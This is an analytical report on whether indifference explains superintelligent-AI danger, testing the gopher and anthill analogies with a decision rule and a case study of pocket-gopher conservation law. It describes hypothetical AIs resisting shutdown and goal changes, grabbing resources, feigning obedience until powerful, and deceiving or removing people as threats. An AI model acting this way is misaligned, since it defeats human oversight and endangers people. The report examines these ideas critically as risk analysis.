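# Gophers, Ants and Gorillas: Whether Indifference Rather Than Malice Explains the Danger From Superintelligent AI

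## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence often use a comparison with gophers, or a similar one with ants, to argue that an AI could destroy humanity without wishing anyone ill. When a construction crew levels a field for new houses, its bulldozers crush or bury the gophers in their burrows. The crew wants flat ground. Nobody on the crew hates gophers or gains anything from their deaths, and the driver may never learn that the animals were there.

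*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes the risk from superintelligent AI to indifference, and compares a superintelligence that wipes out a city to people who destroy an anthill while building a motorway. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a system could do enormous damage without any hostility if its objective were badly specified or careless people controlled it. They say the danger does not depend on the familiar story in which a machine becomes conscious, turns on its makers and sets out to kill them. These claims concern motive. Whether an AI could acquire the means to kill everyone is a separate question, and Sienicki and Sienicki hold that each step from a first failure to extinction needs its own evidence.

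In this report, indifference means giving another being's welfare no weight of its own, whether or not one knows the being is there. Malice means wanting another being's harm for its own sake, even at some loss to oneself. Care means giving another being's welfare some positive weight of its own. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* also applies "indifference" to a well-meaning AI that does not understand what people value, such as their freedom. By the definitions used here, that AI cares about people but misjudges what is good for them. This is a failure of alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them.

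### Intelligence and goals

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) uses it. The intelligence gap is the difference in thinking ability between two kinds of mind. One could measure it by speed, memory or skill at planning, and these measures may give different results.

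Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't count on a superintelligence to be kind just because it is intelligent. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

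Bostrom argues that a very clever mind would not necessarily work out that killing people is wrong and then refrain. He draws partly on David Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rest the thesis on Hume. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

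The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones engineers will build. It allows for a brilliant AI that is kind or cruel as well as one that is indifferent, so it gives no special support to indifference. Showing that indifference is likely requires a further premise. Bostrom briefly offers one when he says that a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are. He wrote this before developers began training large models on human writing, and how well the premise holds up now has to be judged from evidence about real systems.

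A machine that only counts sand and gives people no weight might never harm anyone, so indifference alone doesn't explain the danger. The conflict comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. It would also stop playing if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. More matter and energy would let it play more chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it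 no reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

Bostrom lists five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal may keep acquiring resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to keep rechecking the count, though Bostrom specifies that this assumes the extra checking has no relevant downside. He also grants that an agent with poor technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not find further expansion worthwhile.

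Researchers disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find the arguments for it intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical, and set out to put them in mathematical form. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines both the informal defences and the theorems, and concludes that none of them establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the fear of power-seeking AI. It is easy to accept that resources help with most goals, but the claim that most capable AIs would take so many that people lose everything goes much further. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what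 the agent wants. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the kind of agent the gopher comparison is about.

### Four kinds of harm

Side-effect harm serves no purpose of the one who causes it, as when people build a dam that floods an anthill. Harm through use occurs because the victim, or something the victim needs, is useful, as when a hunter shoots a deer for its meat. Removal is deliberate harm to a being because it is an obstacle or a threat, without hatred. A farmer who poisons the rats in a grain store is an example. Malice is harming a being out of a desire to make it suffer, as when someone torments a stray cat.

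Indifference can explain every case on this list except the tormenting of the cat, where the animal's suffering is the aim. The dam builder, the hunter and the farmer may all give the animals' welfare no weight, and their wish for electricity, meat or grain explains everything they do.

Different kinds can also apply to the same animal. If the crew flattens the field without considering what lives there, the gophers die as a side effect. If it first poisons the burrows because tunnels weaken the foundations, the gophers die by removal. The crew is no more malicious in the second case, but it has noticed the gophers, thought about them and made a plan.

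The bulldozer picture can mislead here because it suggests a victim whom nobody notices. An indifferent agent may pay very close attention to its victims, as hunters do to deer. An AI that gave people no weight might still study them, deceive them and plan against them if that served its goal. Bostrom's argument leads at least as naturally to use and removal as to accident. In a footnote, he remarks that human beings might be threats to a superintelligence and are certainly physical resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, describes harm through use in his much-repeated line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. The forum essay *But why would the AI kill us* adds a case of removal, in which a superintelligence has a reason to stop the people who built it because they might build another.

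### Telling indifference from malice

A simple decision rule makes the difference between the motives exact. Suppose an agent scores each action like this and picks the action with the highest score:

score = (how well the action serves the agent's own goal) + *w* × (the welfare of others)

The number *w* is the weight the agent gives to others. It is zero for indifference, negative for malice and positive for care. The goal term has to leave out any direct interest in how others fare, since *w* covers that.

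When the agent chooses between harming a victim and sparing it, *g* is the net gain to the agent's own goal from choosing harm, and *L* is the welfare the victim would lose. Harm adds *g* to the first part of the score and subtracts *w* × *L* from the second, so the agent harms the victim whenever *g* is greater than *w* × *L*.

When *w* is zero, the victim's loss drops out and only the sign of *g* matters. An indifferent agent harms when harming serves it better than sparing, and stops when the reverse is true. When *w* is below zero, *w* × *L* is negative, so the agent will harm even when *g* is somewhat negative, which means it will accept some loss to itself to go on harming. The table uses invented numbers, with a loss to the victim of 10 and weights of 0.3, 0 and −0.3.

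| Gain to the agent from harming (*g*) | Care | Indifference | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | harms | harms | harms |
| +2 | spares | harms | harms |
| −2 | spares | spares | harms |
| −5 | spares | spares | spares |

In the gopher example, *g* is positive if trapping the gophers and moving them would cost the builder money. A fine for killing them can make *g* negative. An indifferent builder then has the gophers trapped and moved, but a builder who hates them enough kills them anyway and pays the fine.

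When an agent gains a lot by doing harm, we can infer almost nothing about its motive, since even an agent with some care for the victims would go ahead. Most of the harm in the animal comparisons is of this kind, so we can't conclude from the deaths alone that builders give gophers exactly zero weight. An agent that stops may still be malicious, because a mildly malicious agent also stops once it would lose enough by continuing. The informative cases are those in which doing harm leaves the agent slightly worse off.

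Good behaviour can also be mistaken for care. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi and which cooperates with people for as long as that yields more digits. It might seem to care about them for years. Once it expected more digits from a world without people, it would turn on them without any change in its motives.

An observer also has to know what the agent really gains, because harm that looks like a pure loss to the agent may have a hidden payoff or come from a miscalculation. Omohundro mentions another case, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might rewrite its own goals so that it values revenge on anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and then let its opponents see the change. The threat deters them because the agent now means it. By the rule above, the agent has acquired a negative *w* towards its attackers, though it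 began with no ill will. Indifference can therefore lead to malice in principle, though this is a narrow exception.

An indifferent AI's decision therefore depends entirely on *g*. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of an attack by such an AI depends on what it expects from cooperation compared with conflict. An AI that might lose expects less from fighting and has more reason to cooperate. *But why would the AI kill us* assumes an AI that isn't worried about losing and considers only whether the living world contains more energy than it takes to extract. It points out that an AI that can harvest the sun can harvest the biosphere as well. The two works are consistent because they apply the same test to AIs of different strength. The surer an AI is of winning, the less reason it has to cooperate.

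### What an analogy can establish

The gopher story is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such an argument as comparing a source, which people already understand, with a target, which they want to understand. The two are alike in some known respects, so a further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. Here the source is the crew and the gophers, the target is a superintelligence and humanity, and the further feature is destruction without ill will.

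Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they had inhabitants too. These likenesses were real, but Reid could not tell whether life depends on them. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The gopher story can therefore be a good analogy even though people have no fur and live above ground.

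The philosopher Paul Bartha's model, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further feature, and no critical difference in the target that would break that connection. In the field, the gophers die because the crew has the power to clear the ground, wants the ground they live in, gives them little or no weight, and would have to spend more to spare them than to kill them. A relevant difference is anything that removes one of these conditions. If people could bargain with an AI, sparing them might take fewer resources than killing them. If its makers had made it care somewhat about people, it would give them some weight.

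The story's weak point is its assumption that a superintelligence would give people no weight. We can ask builders how much they care about gophers, but how much a superintelligence would care about people is the question in dispute. The story therefore supports a conditional claim: if an AI far more powerful than humanity gives people no weight, and wants something they occupy or need, it can destroy them without malice.

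The comparison is enough to answer someone who thinks that only a hateful machine could be dangerous, because one clear case of ruin without hatred refutes a general rule. It is harder to show that the comparison makes danger from AI more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates analogies that make an idea worth taking seriously from those that raise its probability. Some analogies do predict well. For example, engineers can estimate the stresses in a planned structure from water running through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Nobody has equations that cover both bulldozer crews and AIs. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people regularly mistake such comparisons for arguments and come away with the false impression that they have a specific, credible model of AI.

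The outcome the comparison suggests also depends on which pair of animals is chosen. In Bostrom's fable, sparrows plan to raise an owl chick as their servant, and he clearly hints that it will end badly for them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* grants that this could happen with AI, but argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or leaving one another alone. The reply addresses the right question, which is how often each outcome occurs. But the parties in its examples all have some power over one another, and gophers have none over a construction crew. Whether people would be more like those parties or like the gophers depends on how wide the intelligence gap became and how much power came with it.

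## Gophers and the bulldozer, ants and the dam

Written out step by step, the argument behind the gopher story looks like this:

1. The stronger party has a goal.
2. Reaching that goal changes the land so much that whatever lives there dies.
3. The weaker party lives there.
4. The weaker party's welfare has no weight in the stronger party's plan.
5. So the stronger party kills the weaker one without hating it.

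The story also takes for granted that the gophers can't stop the bulldozer and that saving them would cost the builder something.

### The versions people tell

The gopher story is a common variant with no named author. The closest printed version is about field mice. In *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book warning about AI, Barrat asks whether we consult field mice before we plough up their dens to grow crops, or laboratory monkeys before we crush their heads to study sports injuries. We hate neither animal, he says, and a superintelligent AI wouldn't have to hate us to destroy us. The mice die as a side effect of farming, but the monkeys are harmed because researchers need their bodies for the experiment.

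The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his version in 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers. A teacher had complained of having the same "Terminator Conversation" with every class, and thought the real danger was software that ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote themselves. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the worry. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The ants drown because a capable person is pursuing a worthwhile goal that doesn't take them into account.

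Elsewhere in the same session, Hawking endorsed Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, and said an AI's pursuit of them could cause problems for the people who lose those resources. Here the harm comes from an AI taking people's resources for its own use, so the dam illustrates only part of what worried him.

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris also uses ants as his example in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He says that we don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them, for example by stepping over them on the pavement. But when their presence seriously conflicts with one of our goals, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He worries that we will build machines that treat us with similar disregard.

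Elon Musk compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a road in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which he publicised on Twitter in April 2018 (Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, Musk said that if an AI has a goal and humanity happens to be in the way, it will destroy humanity "without even thinking about it". He was more careful in a New York Times podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher, where he called this "a risk not a prediction", according to the blogger Tony in *Elon Musk Podcast*. Swisher recalled that Musk had once said AI would treat us like house cats, and had later switched to anthills.

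In Yudkowsky's version, builders put up a skyscraper over an ant heap. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes him as saying that the builders aren't trying to kill the ants.

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) interviews Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. In one of the forecast's endings, AIs pretend to be obedient until they have enough power to stop pretending, then kill everyone. Douthat suggests that they would do it the way a gardener exterminates rabbits that make it a little harder to grow carrots, and Kokotajlo agrees. People often tell this kind of story alongside the anthill story, but the gardener has noticed the rabbits and sets out to kill them. This report calls that removal and classes the dam example as side-effect harm.

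### A builder and forty gophers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the fourth premise, that the animals' welfare has no weight. Under the decision rule, an agent harms others whenever its net gain from doing so, *g*, is greater than *w* × *L*, where *w* is the weight it gives the victims and *L* is the welfare they lose.

Suppose a builder finds 40 gophers on a site. Trapping and moving them would cost $150 each, or $6,000 in total, and would delay the work by three days at $2,000 a day, which adds another $6,000. Flattening the field with the gophers in it therefore saves $12,000, which is *g*. If each death counts as one unit of lost welfare, *L* is 40, and *w* is the number of dollars the builder would give up to save one gopher. For one builder *w* is $50, for a second it is zero, and for a third it is −$50, because this builder dislikes gophers enough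 to pay up to $50 to have one killed.

If sparing the gophers costs $12,000, all three builders flatten the field. Suppose a conservation group offers to trap the gophers over a weekend, and the builder pays only $1,000 for a fence. The builder who cares a little now spares them, because 40 gophers at $50 each are worth $2,000 to that builder. If the group also pays $2,000 for the animals, sparing them earns the builder a net $1,000, and only the builder who dislikes gophers still kills them.

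| What sparing the gophers costs (*g*) | *w* = $50 | *w* = 0 | *w* = −$50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | kills | kills | kills |
| $1,000 | spares | kills | kills |
| −$1,000 (a profit) | spares | spares | kills |

At the full cost, the gophers survive only if the builder values each one at more than $300. The fourth premise, that the victims' welfare counts for nothing, is therefore stronger than the argument needs. Their welfare only has to count for too little to change the plan.

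Harris's ants fit this weaker premise better than the original one. Someone who steps over an ant gives up a fraction of a second for it, so they give the ant some weight. The same person wouldn't redesign a building to save an anthill, because that would take far more effort. An AI that cared about people as much as Harris's pedestrian cares about ants could still destroy them, though it might also spare them if that took little enough effort. Swisher recalls Musk saying that you don't kick over an anthill "unless you're kind of a jerk". Kicking it takes a little effort and gains nothing, so by the rule only someone who gives the ants negative weight would do it.

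Harris also makes the bolder claim that "the slightest divergence" between a superintelligence's goals and ours could destroy us. In the example, a slight difference changes the outcome only near the cutoff. A builder who values a gopher at $310 saves all 40 and one who values it at $290 kills them all, but builders who value a gopher at $900 and at $1,000 both spare the field. Harris's ants don't support the claim either, because people and ants want very different things from a building site.

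### Not knowing and not caring

The driver of the bulldozer may not know that anything lives under the field, or may know and carry on. The gophers die either way, and people who retell these stories tend not to distinguish the two cases. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells Hawking's example with engineers who "don't care or even notice", though Hawking wrote nothing about failing to notice. Newport, explaining Yudkowsky's view, writes that we would matter so little to the machines that they wouldn't consider us at all.

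In the decision rule, the victims don't affect the choice when *w* × *L* is zero, which happens if either factor is zero. Even a driver who is fond of gophers sets *L* to zero after concluding that the field is empty. A driver who knows about the gophers but gives them no weight has *w* at zero. Telling the driver about the gophers would distinguish the two cases, because the one who is fond of them would stop and the indifferent one would keep working.

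Builders can also fail to learn that gophers are present because they don't care about them. Suppose a builder who would give up $400 to save a gopher thinks there is a 30% chance that a new field holds 40 of them. By this builder's own values, flattening the field without checking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 × $400, or $4,800. A survey costs $500, and moving any gophers it finds adds an expected 0.3 × $12,000, for a total of $4,100, so this builder pays for the survey. A builder who gives gophers no weight has no reason to spend the $500, so he skips the survey and can truthfully say afterwards that nobody knew the gophers were there.

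A superintelligence would know about people, because they would have built it and given it its first tasks, and they might be able to switch it off. It could therefore resemble only the bulldozer driver who knows the gophers are there and carries on, so telling it that people live here would not help.

Ignorance is a more realistic problem with weaker systems. A program that runs a chemical plant might contain no information about the people who live downstream. The oblivious bulldozer driver is a better picture of that program than of a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI doesn't have to surpass humans in every field to be hard to control, if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions.

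Knowledge also makes an indifferent agent more dangerous. Barrat remarks that a hurricane isn't trying to kill us any more than it is trying to make sandwiches. Because a hurricane has no goals, it is a clearer case of harm without malice than a dam, but it also won't look for a way around a sea wall. An AI with a goal and a good understanding of people might look for ways around the defenses they build, so a lack of malice is much less reassuring in an AI than in the weather.

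An accident is usually something that nobody intended or foresaw. A driver who doesn't know about the gophers kills them by accident in this sense. Hawking's dam builder doesn't want the ants dead but knows they will drown and goes ahead, so their deaths aren't accidental. Similarly, if a company flooded a valley knowing that people lived there, nobody would accept that they died by accident, even if the company didn't aim to kill them. A superintelligence that gave people no weight would be in the same position as that company. Its developers might have neither wanted nor foreseen the deaths, so the same event could be an accident on their part and a knowing choice on the AI's.

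### What the conclusion rests on

The dam and the bulldozer show that catastrophe doesn't require malice, but when a machine has no malice, its indifference isn't necessarily the cause. Besides badly specified objectives, Sienicki and Sienicki name unexpected generalisation, harmful human use and unsafe institutional incentives as sources of danger. Someone who uses an AI to commit mass murder may be full of hatred, and a company that releases a dangerous system too early may care about its customers. The gopher comparison covers neither case, because people make the decisive choices in both.

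The comparison applies to a superintelligence only if the AI has the power to override people, pursues a goal that takes up a lot of physical space or material, and gives people too little weight for them to affect its plans. The gopher story assumes the power, since the crew already has a bulldozer, so it can't help us judge whether intelligence would give an AI that power. People who warn about AI usually argue that it would. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records six chains of this type from four speakers. They hold that a vastly more intelligent being can predict and exploit people, who then can't control it or negotiate with it.

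The assumption about the goal is easy to miss because anyone who builds houses obviously needs land, whereas an AI's goal might need very little. The forum essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* states the assumption openly: at least one superintelligence would take all the sunlight, though each might stop at a few gigawatts. The essay's short answer is that companies wouldn't be satisfied with a modest AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

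This is a good reason to expect companies to keep building AIs that get a lot done, but less reason to expect an AI that needs the whole planet, because a company can earn a fortune from one that writes software in a few data centres. Still, a single AI with a vast physical goal and enough power would be sufficient to create the danger, and the more AIs companies build, the more chances for one to turn out that way.

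The low weight is the most disputed assumption. *Why They Disagree* includes 14 chains from 12 speakers concluding that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Their equivalent of the fourth premise is the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. That may well be true, but it makes indifference likely only if developers end up with something close to a random pick from those goals. Most possible ways of piling up bricks are not houses, but builders still produce houses because they understand bricks. The people who train AIs understand much less about how goals form in them. So the counting argument has some force when developers have little control over the goals an AI learns, and loses it as their control improves.

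### Whether a wider gap brings more indifference

Hawking thought it possible that machines would exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes from gaps like this that the wider the gap, the more indifferent superintelligent beings may be towards humans. A weight of zero can't shrink any further, so "more indifferent" has to mean that the weight *w* falls towards zero as the gap grows.

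Besides the anthill under the motorway, Eden's examples are pigs, which we keep in cramped cages because we like bacon, and the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction. In the last two cases, the harm comes from using the animals. They show that people give animals little weight, but not that this weight depends on the gap in intelligence. The American mink, a close relative of the sea mink, still exists, and nobody thinks greater intelligence saved it. In Harris's example, a person steps over ants on the pavement but destroys them on a building site, though the gap in intelligence is the same in both places.

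Eden's claim also conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that making an AI smarter doesn't in itself make it care less about people. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes the opposite view, that a superintelligence will be kinder than humans because humans became kinder and less violent as they advanced. The paper answers this view with the same thesis.

Perhaps people find it harder to sympathise with a creature the less its mind resembles their own. But that would be a fact about human psychology, and Eden warns against assuming that AIs will develop human traits. An AI that lacked sympathy would give people no weight from the beginning, when it was no cleverer than they were, so a widening gap in intelligence could not make it care less.

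Greater ability can still change what an agent does without changing its weights, because it changes the cost of sparing the victims. In the original example, saving each gopher costs $300, so the builder who would give up $400 for a gopher spares the field. If the business becomes so productive that a day's delay costs $20,000, sparing the field costs $66,000, or $1,650 per gopher, and the same builder flattens it. To the neighbours, the builder would seem to have stopped caring. But a more capable builder might also own a machine that finds and moves all 40 gophers in a few minutes for $100. Each gopher would then cost $2.50 to save, and even the builder with a weight of only $50 would save them.

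## How people in fact treat gophers and other wild animals

In Thurston County, Washington, a builder who wants to clear land where the Mazama pocket gopher lives needs a permit and usually has to pay for the habitat the project destroys. The gopher story depends on the claim that builders flatten fields without giving the animals enough weight to change their plans, which is no longer quite true there.

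### The Mazama pocket gopher

Mazama pocket gophers are small burrowing rodents that eat roots and live in loose, well-drained prairie soil. Washington State once had eight subspecies. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2012) proposed to list four of them as threatened under the Endangered Species Act. It found a fifth, the Tacoma pocket gopher, already extinct, and decided that the other three did not need federal protection.

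The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service made the listing final in April 2014. Its *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Threatened Species Status* (2014) attributes the decline mainly to lost habitat. People had built on the prairie, and trees and shrubs had spread over much of the rest because people put out the fires that had kept it open. Less than 10% of the original prairie in the area was left. The agency also named military training, attacks by cats and dogs, and trapping and poisoning as threats.

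The Act forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes killing it, trapping it, or wrecking its habitat badly enough to kill or injure it. A landowner needs an incidental take permit before causing such harm as a result, but not the purpose, of a lawful project. This is very close to what this report calls side-effect harm, such as a builder's bulldozer killing gophers.

For several years, getting permission to build was slow. Inspectors had to visit a site three times, 30 days apart, between June and October, according to Fox News' *Construction a threat to Mazama pocket gopher*. An owner with gophers might then need a federal permit as well as the county's. In 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave the county a 30-year permit, according to the agency's *Thurston County's Plan for Pocket Gophers, Other Species, Approved* (2022). Since January 2023, most builders have dealt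 only with the county.

Thurston County's *Habitat Conservation Plan (HCP) Home* sets out what property owners must do. The owner checks whether the property is on the county's habitat map and designs the project to avoid the habitat as far as possible. County staff visit the land, check the design and may ask for changes. The owner then pays a fee based on how much habitat the project affects, and the county uses the money to protect land elsewhere. Over 30 years, the plan covers up to 9,500 acres of development and preserves about 3,500 acres.

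By October 2023 the county had received 123 applications and about $763,000 in fees, according to The JOLT News' *Thurston County processes 123 applications for Habitat Conservation Plan review*. One large subdivision that affected 40 acres of habitat accounted for $540,000 of this, or $13,500 an acre. The state survey by LeGrande, Henry and Keren (2025), *Mazama Pocket Gopher Survey Report*, estimates that about 2,782 gophers live on 692 acres at Olympia Airport, or four to the acre. If the subdivision's habitat was as crowded as the airport, its developer paid roughly $3,400 per gopher, whereas sparing the 40 gophers in the invented example of the builder cost $300 each.

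But the developer paid that money to build on the habitat, and the gophers living there may well have died. The invented builder could trap the animals and move them, but this rarely works with real gophers. Researchers moved 210 gophers from the airport to a wildlife area in 2009, and only 17 survived, according to The Chronicle's *Threatened Gophers Pitted Against Landowners in Thurston County*. Contractors still ask the state to move gophers as a quick fix. At a December 2025 meeting recorded by the MPG Working Group (2026), which brings together the agencies and land trusts involved, a state official called emergency relocation "a false solution" because the gophers die trying to get back. A federal official at the same meeting said the shortage was of land, not gophers. Sparing the animals mostly means leaving their land undeveloped, which costs as much as the land is worth.

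Some landowners have been furious. Fox News interviewed a couple who had tried for over a year to get a permit for a house on their eight acres, after inspectors found a single gopher mound. They offered to set aside one acre, but the county still refused. A homebuilder had to fence off 64% of a lot slightly larger than an acre. A large developer bought 77 acres for gophers in a process that took several years and cost $3 million. County commissioner Gary Edwards complained that the rich could carry on building while poorer people couldn't. In response to some of his other complaints, MyNorthwest's *Don't blame the gophers* says that nobody is barred from developing gopher land, and that owners only have to make up for the damage and pay. That was true in law, but it can't have been much comfort to a family with one plot and no permit.

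Other critics objected to the federal listing itself. Wood (2014), writing for a property-rights group in *FWS dismisses state and local protections of gopher as too flexible*, argued that state and local rules already protected the gophers. The federal agency had looked at those rules and found them too weak. Four small cities in the area, Rainier, Roy, Tenino and Yelm, did not require builders to check for gophers.

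The listing does not seem to have stopped construction. *Endangered Species Listings*, from the regional planning council (TRPC), finds that cities and towns issued more housing permits on the soils gophers prefer in the five years after the 2014 listing than in the five years before it. The earlier period included the slump after the 2008 financial crisis, so the rise by itself means little. But permit trends after 2014 were also in line with those of the previous fifteen years.

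### What made the bulldozer wait

The law can change what builders do without making them care about gophers. In the decision rule, it changes *g*, the builder's net gain from doing harm, but not *w*, the weight the builder gives the victims. Suppose a builder who gives gophers no weight faces the subdivision's rate of $13,500 an acre. That builder will move a road off an acre of habitat if moving it costs $10,000, but will pay the fee and build there if moving it costs $20,000.

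The law depended on people suing to enforce it, which let a fairly small number who cared about prairie animals bind a much larger number who didn't. The federal agency proposed the listing to meet its obligations under a legal settlement. According to the Issaquah Reporter, it also said that because of the lawsuit it couldn't wait for a study of whether the gophers were genetically separate subspecies. Edwards, who opposed the fee, told Fox News that the county was trying to avoid being sued by environmental groups.

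In its *Questions & Answers*, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service justifies the protection largely by what gophers and prairies do for other species and for people. Gopher tunnels loosen the soil and shelter frogs and lizards, and the prairies help refill the groundwater that nearby towns drink. An agent with no concern for gophers could accept the reason about drinking water.

Protecting gophers also takes money that a place where people struggled to feed themselves would probably not spend on rodents. The county agreed in April 2024 to pay $149,500 for five acres near Tenino, as The JOLT News' *County authorizes first Habitat Conservation Plan acquisition of land* reported. The city of Tumwater, which is preparing its own plan, expects to need 1,015 acres at a cost of $55 million over 30 years, according to The JOLT News' *State legislature allocates funds for Tumwater's acquisition of protected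 species' habitats* (2024).

Some gophers also survive because people want open ground for other reasons. The largest population in the state survey lives at an airport, where planes need flat land without trees. Others live on the artillery range of a nearby army base. Training there kills some gophers and damages their habitat, but it has also kept houses off the prairie. A being can therefore also benefit from plans that are indifferent to it, though it then depends on those plans staying the same.

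The gophers did nothing to bring about their own protection. Other humans restrained the builders, backed by courts and police that the builders couldn't ignore. The case shows that an indifferent agent can be restrained by someone with power over it. People facing a superintelligence would need either an AI that already gave their interests some weight or some other power able to hold it to rules. Human law might do this while the AI is still weak enough to be stopped. After that, the law would restrain the AI only if other AIs supported the law or the AI's own goals favored obeying it.

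### Poisoned grain and traps

Farmers and foresters also kill gophers, but unlike builders they do it on purpose, because gophers eat crops and young trees. Washington biologists have records of Mazama gophers at several sites only because somebody trapped and killed them there, on Christmas tree farms, in a nursery and in a livestock pasture. As recently as 1995, researchers tested rodent poison on gophers in Thurston County.

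Trapping the listed subspecies is now illegal, even for pest control, though the federal agency worries that homeowners trying to kill moles will kill gophers by mistake. Within twenty years, the same animal in the same county went from being used to test poison to being a reason to delay a housing development, although the intelligence gap between gophers and people had not changed. People can still legally trap and poison other kinds of pocket gopher in most of the western United States.

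The campaign against prairie dogs was far larger. These are burrowing squirrels that live in colonies on the Great Plains, and ranchers wanted the grass they ate to go to cattle instead. From the early twentieth century, government agencies and ranchers put out poisoned grain across the plains. The Fish and Wildlife Service estimated in a 2009 review that colonies of black-tailed prairie dogs had once covered 80 million acres or more. They covered about 364,000 acres by 1961 and had recovered to about 2.4 million by the time of the review. Poison was one cause of the decline. Farmers also ploughed up the land, and plague, which reached North America around 1900, wiped out whole colonies.

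In this case of removal, the people who laid the poisoned grain knew exactly where the animals were and intended to kill them, but they did so because they wanted grass. A 1901 Kansas law lets local officials poison prairie dogs on private land and bill the owner, even if the owner is among the minority who want to keep them.

There is some evidence that the poisoning didn't always pay. *An Economic Analysis of Black-Tailed Prairie Dog Control* (Collins, Workman and Uresk, 1984) found that in a South Dakota programme the extra grass was worth less than the cost of the poisoning. This can be explained without malice, although malice would also lead people to do harm at a loss. The government paid for much of the poisoning on public land, and the ranchers who grazed cattle there got the grass, so for them *g* was still positive. People can also easily overestimate how much an animal costs them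 when they see it eating grass.

Killing animals deliberately sets a worse precedent for people than killing them incidentally during construction. Gophers under a housing estate might survive if the builder chose a different field, but poisoners went wherever the prairie dogs were. People are much more capable of interfering with an AI's plans than prairie dogs are with a rancher's, so an indifferent AI has more reason to act against people deliberately.

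### What drives species into decline

Gophers and prairie dogs might not be representative of wild species as a whole. The broadest review is the 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that does for biodiversity roughly what the UN's climate panel does for climate. It estimated that around a million species face extinction, and ranked the direct causes of nature's decline since 1970. On land and in fresh water, changes in land use, chiefly the spread of farming, came first, and direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, came second. In the sea the order was reversed, because of fishing.

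The table lists the five main causes in their overall order and classifies each by the kind of harm. The classification is this report's, not IPBES's.

| Cause of decline | Main kind of harm | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in land and sea use | Side effect | Killing pests on the new farmland is removal |
| Direct exploitation | Use | Unwanted animals caught in nets die as a side effect |
| Climate change | Side effect | |
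| Pollution | Side effect | Pesticides are meant to kill their targets |
| Invasive species | Side effect | People released some of them on purpose, as food or to control pests |

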